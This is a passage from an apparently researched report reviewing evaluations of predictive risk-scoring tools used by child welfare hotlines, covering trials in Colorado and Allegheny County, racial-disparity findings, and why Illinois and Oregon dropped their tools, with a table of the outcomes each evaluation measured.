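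Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. Notes from meetings where the score was available mentioned siblings, custody and changes over time somewhat more often. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases. If this explanation is right, a score trained on another outcome, or even a good summary of the family's history, might have worked as well, but the trial didn't compare the score with either alternative.

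Fitzpatrick and colleagues ran a similar trial in another Colorado county and found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. They randomized teams by day, so a family referred twice could be in both groups, and the pandemic disrupted the trial. According to Grimon and Mills, it was too small to detect effects on children.

### Children on either side of a cutoff

Allegheny's default rule also lets researchers compare families who score just above the cutoff for a default investigation with those just below it. The two groups should be similar, but staff are more likely to investigate the first. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) used this difference to estimate how investigation affects children's health. Children just above the cutoff had fewer injuries and more preventive care over the next two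 months.

Preventive care is the closest outcome to well-being in the Allegheny evaluations. But an investigator can arrange it with one phone call, so it may not last beyond the two months. Investigations also made parents more likely to go to jail, which might protect some children but leave others without their caregiver. The researchers attribute the health gains to the investigation itself, not to removal or a parent's jailing.

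The comparison tests the effect of being investigated at one particular score, so it provides little evidence about the tool as a whole. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills estimated that requiring teams to investigate more high-scoring children would have added little benefit, because the high-scoring children whom teams screened out after seeing the score were no longer much worse off than average.

The widest study, Eiermann's *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, covers more than one million investigations in 121 American counties. After agencies adopted predictive tools, they confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children and more often among poor children. Repeat confirmations didn't fall. The study's breadth makes it a useful check on results from one or two counties, but confirmations record what agencies concluded, which may differ from what happened to the child.

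### What screeners do with a score

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed Allegheny County's hotline staff. Screeners were trying to decide whether a child was safe now, given what the caller had said, while the model was trained to predict whether the child would be removed from home within two years. Staff knew about this mismatch and took it into account when deciding how much to rely on the score.

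The developers intended the score to add this longer view, and it can complement the screeners' judgment, as it seems to have done in Colorado. But the difference between the two judgments makes it harder to evaluate the screeners. If a caller says that a toddler is alone in an apartment tonight, someone should visit, even if the family has no history and the agency is unlikely to remove the child. An evaluation that uses removal as the test of accuracy would count that visit as a mistake.

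A companion study by Cheng and colleagues (2022) looked at race. A blog post about the study, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), describes sitting beside a worker who had to decide on a report about a one-year-old. A relative had reported cocaine use and a filthy house, and the records showed past drug problems. When the agency sent someone to check, the house was clean and the mother had been sober for a year, but the father said he was using again. A history of drug problems can raise a family's score, and the worker could weigh that history against what the visitor had seen.

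Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had used the scores alone and investigated the highest-scoring referrals. According to a news story published by the Pulitzer Center, the county would then have investigated two-thirds of the Black children reported and about half of the others. The workers' decisions reduced this gap from about 20 percentage points to 9.

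In reply, Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never meant to use the tool on its own. They compare workers' decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Both findings can be true, because workers with the score may treat Black and white children more alike than they would without it, and more alike than if the county followed the score alone.

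Estimates from the Colorado trial suggest that using the score alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose without it, and that gaps between groups were smallest when workers saw the score. The results for Black children are less certain because only about 170 took part.

The reply is convincing as long as staff are free to disagree with the score. In the first two years, Allegheny's staff investigated only 61 percent of the referrals that the tool marked for automatic investigation. A county that pushed its staff to agree with the score more often would move closer to Cheng and colleagues' hypothetical case.

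### Why Illinois and Oregon stopped

Illinois dropped Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, which predicted deaths and serious injuries, in 2017. The head of the state's child welfare agency told the Chicago Tribune that the software "didn't seem to be predicting much". It had given more than 4,100 children at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury within two years. If those probabilities had been right, about 3,700 of them would have died or been seriously injured. The tool also failed to flag some children who died.

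The state complained about accuracy and didn't ask for a different target. But the target was rare, which probably contributed to the failure.

Oregon stopped using its hotline tool in June 2022. The tool, inspired by Allegheny's, predicted whether a child would enter foster care or be the subject of a future investigation. Rittenhouse and colleagues say the state acted after people raised concerns that the tool could disproportionately affect Black families. Ho and Burke reported for the Associated Press that Oregon would switch to Structured Decision Making.

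Oregon's stated concern was race rather than the model's target, but the two are connected when a model predicts an agency's decisions. The replacement has a similar target.

### Which outcomes the evaluations covered

None of these evaluations reports a main result on schooling or on how children say they are doing. The Colorado trial comes closest to measuring mental health, but its measure combines self-harm with assaults. The effect on that measure could be due to chance.

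The evaluations also provide almost no evidence about permanency. Several count removals, but none of their main results shows whether the removed children moved repeatedly or ended up in a lasting home. The table lists removals under safety because evaluators mostly treated them as a sign of danger.

| Evaluation | Safety | Permanency | Well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allegheny, first evaluation (Allegheny County Department of Human Services) | Investigations, new referrals, cases opened | None | None |
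| Allegheny, second evaluation (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince) | Investigations, new referrals, cases opened, removals | None | None |
| Allegheny, racial gaps (Rittenhouse and colleagues) | Investigations, removals, substantiated allegations | None | None |
| Allegheny, cutoff for default investigation (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey) | Injuries | None | Preventive health care |
| Northampton trial (Baron and colleagues) | New referrals, foster placements | None | None |
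| 121 counties (Eiermann) | Confirmed maltreatment | None | None |
| Colorado trial (Grimon and Mills) | Hospital visits for injury and maltreatment, new referrals, removals | None | Avoidable emergency visits, self-harm (counted with assaults) |
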